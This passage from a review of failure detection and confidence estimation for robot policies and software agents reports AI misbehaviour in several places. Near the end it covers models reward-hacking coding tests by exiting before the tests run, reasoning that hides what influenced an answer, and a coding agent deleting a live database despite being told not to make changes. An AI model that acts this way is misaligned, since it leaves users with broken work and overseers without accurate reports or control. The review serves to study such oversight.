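The researchers tried nine scores on four simulated tasks, including putting a square part on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They also tried them on a real two-armed robot folding a towel and wiping up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the simulated camera by 10 cm partway through a run, crumpled the real towel and left a spatula beside it, or replaced a white or grey towel with a green one.

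They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly left unflagged. Random guessing would give 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those figures somewhat overstate what to expect in practice, since an engineer has to choose a score before knowing which will do best.

A detector with 76% accuracy also raises many false alarms when failures are rare. If a robot fails in one run in ten, and the detector correctly identifies 76% of failures and 76% of successes, only about a quarter of its alarms will be correct.

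The average alarm usually came before a successful run would have ended, so a failing robot could be stopped before it ran out of time. But some alarms came only as the failure happened. In one example the alarm came as the square part slipped from the gripper, and in another as the second fold of the towel failed. An alarm that comes as an object slips would be too late to keep a glass from breaking.

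On the real robot, most scores also raised too many false alarms in unfamiliar conditions when the threshold was calibrated only on runs in ordinary conditions, sometimes flagging nearly every successful run as a failure. Recalibrating with successful runs in the new conditions helped, but engineers can do that only for conditions they already know about. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of these false alarms were partly justified, because the successful runs were often slow and jerky.

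### SAFE: tasks the detector has never seen

A failure detector built for one task, such as handling towels, is of little use to a robot that may be asked to do anything. Gu and colleagues trained their detector, SAFE, on successful and failed runs from several tasks, then tested it on others. SAFE takes the model's internal features just before the model turns them into movements, and converts them into a failure score using a network of only one or two layers.

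The simulated tests covered 18 tasks and three robot models (with a second version of one). The real-world tests used a single-armed robot and 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The main measure was ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 50 is no better than guessing.

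On new tasks, SAFE averaged 78 in simulation, but no method exceeded 64 on the real robot. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, failures on different tasks had often produced similar internal features, which was the reason to expect one detector to work for all tasks.

Their thresholds were also set by conformal calibration, but the guarantee only partly held. False alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of the five sets of tests because the new tasks differed from those used for calibration.

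Gu and colleagues marked by hand when each failed run went wrong, and found that SAFE could raise an alarm early in a run, potentially before that point. In two examples from the real robot, however, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped.

### Later detectors

SAFE's training data labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if most of the run went well. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses labels for individual moments instead. Its detector first learns from signs that need no human labels, such as inconsistent plans, a motionless arm or very large movements. People then label each moment of the 15% of training runs for which the detector's predictions are least certain.

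The table gives ROC-AUC on seven new simulated tasks, after training on three others. The robot models are π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA.

| Robot model | SAFE, each moment | FailureSpot, each moment | SAFE, whole run | FailureSpot, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 67.7 | 81.8 |
| π0-FAST | 81.9 | 85.8 | 69.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenVLA | 64.7 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

This is a large improvement for π0, but the new detector could not distinguish failed OpenVLA runs from successful ones at all. The reason may be that OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. A good result with one robot model is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work with another.

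At the most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm time was earlier than the average start of failure. Ma and colleagues do not give the warning time in seconds, and premature alarms can make the average earlier. All the experiments were in simulation.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the calibration problem by adding clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibration. This gave better results than SAFE both in simulation and on a real robot. On the real robot running π0, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41 and the improved method 0.54, averaged over many thresholds. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of failures caught. A rule that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Such a rule is useless in practice, but the result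 shows that these detectors are still far from reliable use on real robots.

Some researchers monitor the robot with a general vision-language model, which can describe images and answer questions about them. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a detector that first looks for anomalies and then uses such a model to discard the harmless ones. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compares three of these models in three robot case studies. The model that classified situations best did not always warn earliest, so engineers have to decide which matters more. Vision-language models also take longer to run than a small network.

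None of these experiments shows how many seconds would be left for a person to respond, but an automatic response needs less time. In Cao and colleagues' trial of anytime-valid monitoring, a robot arm of this kind had fewer unsafe runs when each alarm triggered an automatic intervention.

### Asking a software agent how it will do

A software agent uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. It seldom has a simulator of its task, so it usually can't calculate its chances of success the way a robot using Factorized Machine Self-Confidence can, but a user can ask it to estimate them.

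Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after coding tasks. The agents were consistently overconfident. In one case they predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Although agents had less information before the task, their estimates then tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates from an ordinary review afterwards. The difference was not always significant. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when told to look for bugs in the work. An ordinary review may lead a model to find reasons why its solution is right.

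*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also reports overconfidence. Every model tested was overconfident, though most could predict their successes better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting which tasks they would complete.

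The same researchers let models decide whether to accept work when failure carried a penalty. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose an agent gains 1 point if a job succeeds and loses 1 point if it fails. An agent that believes it has a 77% chance of success expects to gain 0.54 points, so it accepts. If its real chance is 22%, it loses 0.56 points on average. Some models, but not all, became less overconfident after seeing their own failures.

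If an agent is overconfident by a consistent amount, software can correct its reported confidence before anyone sees it. But this doesn't help if the agent reports 80% for almost every task, and the correction may be wrong for a new kind of task.

### Stated confidence, repeated samples and trained predictors

Asking for a number is cheap and works with any model. An alternative is to run the model several times and measure how far the results agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, group answers that mean the same thing and calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

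entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, it is 0.90, which suggests that the model is guessing.

Agreement between repeated attempts is harder to use as an indicator with agents. Running an hour-long task ten times takes ten times as much computation, and some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be repeated just to compare the results. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of correctness, because two very different programs may both be correct, and a model that has learned something false will repeat the same mistake every time.

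Engineers can also train a predictor on records of past successes and failures. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used features from an agent's whole run, such as how its certainty changed from step to step. A simple model built on these features was better calibrated than the alternatives on eight sets of tasks. Such predictors need records of earlier runs and can lose accuracy on new kinds of task. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models trained to predict whether they could answer a question were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

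The SAFE experiments allow a direct comparison, although on robots. They did not ask the robot for its confidence in words. The nearest equivalent was the probability that the model assigned to its own output. These are averages for OpenVLA and π0-FAST on new simulated tasks:

| Method | ROC-AUC | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its own output (best version) | 61.6 | Almost none |
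| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 70.0 | More than twice the planning time for π0-FAST |
| Trained predictor (SAFE's simplest version) | 77.0 | Under a millisecond, plus labelled runs for training |

The trained predictor did best on average, but a consistency measure beat it for π0-FAST. On the real robot, the model's own output probability scored 48.6 on new tasks, no better than chance. For software agents, it would be reasonable to train a predictor where enough records exist, and to use the agent's own score only as a rough ranking of tasks until there are enough records to interpret it.

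### Written reasoning as a signal

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. A person or another model can read this reasoning during the task and may spot a problem in time to prevent it. For example, an agent filling in a form might write, "I can't find the customer's address, so I'll use a likely one." The problem would be harder to spot in the completed form, where the invented address looks like any other.

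Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps in detecting cheating. The model had learned to cheat during training on coding tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests ran. A second model that saw only the actions caught 60% of two common kinds of cheating, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

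This is good evidence that a model's reasoning can be informative, but the reasoning is more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out, because a model may not mention what influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

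The value of monitoring a model's reasoning can also change from one model to the next. In "Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI reports a decrease in the monitorability of that model's reasoning, or how well a reader can infer the model's behaviour from what it writes. Engineers who measured a reasoning monitor's error rate on an earlier model would need to measure it again on the new one, as they would after retraining a network that steers an aircraft. Baker and colleagues also advise caution about training models on the content of their reasoning, because this can make the reasoning less informative.

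### Can it do the task, and is it doing only that?

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, although he had told it not to make changes. The agent was capable of running the command, so even a perfect estimate of its competence would have been high at that moment and given no warning.

A competence indicator estimates whether the agent can complete the task, while a scope indicator has to detect whether the agent is staying within what its user asked for and allowed. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, an agent that edits only the permitted file but makes bad edits is within scope but not competent.

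The two can even move in opposite directions. When a coding agent makes a program skip its tests, every test appears to pass, so a measure of competence based on test results goes up. Robots have the same problem in a milder form. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, such as one that smoothly puts the wrong cup in the sink, because its features look familiar and its plans agree with each other.

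The evidence is better for indicators of competence. Researchers can usually tell whether a robot folded the towel or a program works, so they can count an indicator's errors over hundreds of runs, as they did in the experiments above. Those counts also show the indicator's weaknesses, such as overconfidence and poor results on new tasks.

Evidence that an agent is staying within scope depends on whether someone has written the limits down. Software outside the model can check exactly whether the agent opened a forbidden folder, spent more than £50 or contacted a new address, without estimating the model's confidence. It can also block the action instead of just warning about it. But users leave most of their limits unstated. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space rarely adds that it must not delete the family photographs. The agent needs permission to delete files for this task,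 so it could delete the photographs without breaking any stated rule.

Detecting that kind of overstep requires a judgement about what the user meant. The cheating experiment is encouraging, but it covered two known kinds of cheating in one training environment. Measuring how many breaches of unstated limits a monitor misses would be much harder, because people may disagree about what the instruction allowed, and some breaches are discovered only when someone looks for the photographs.
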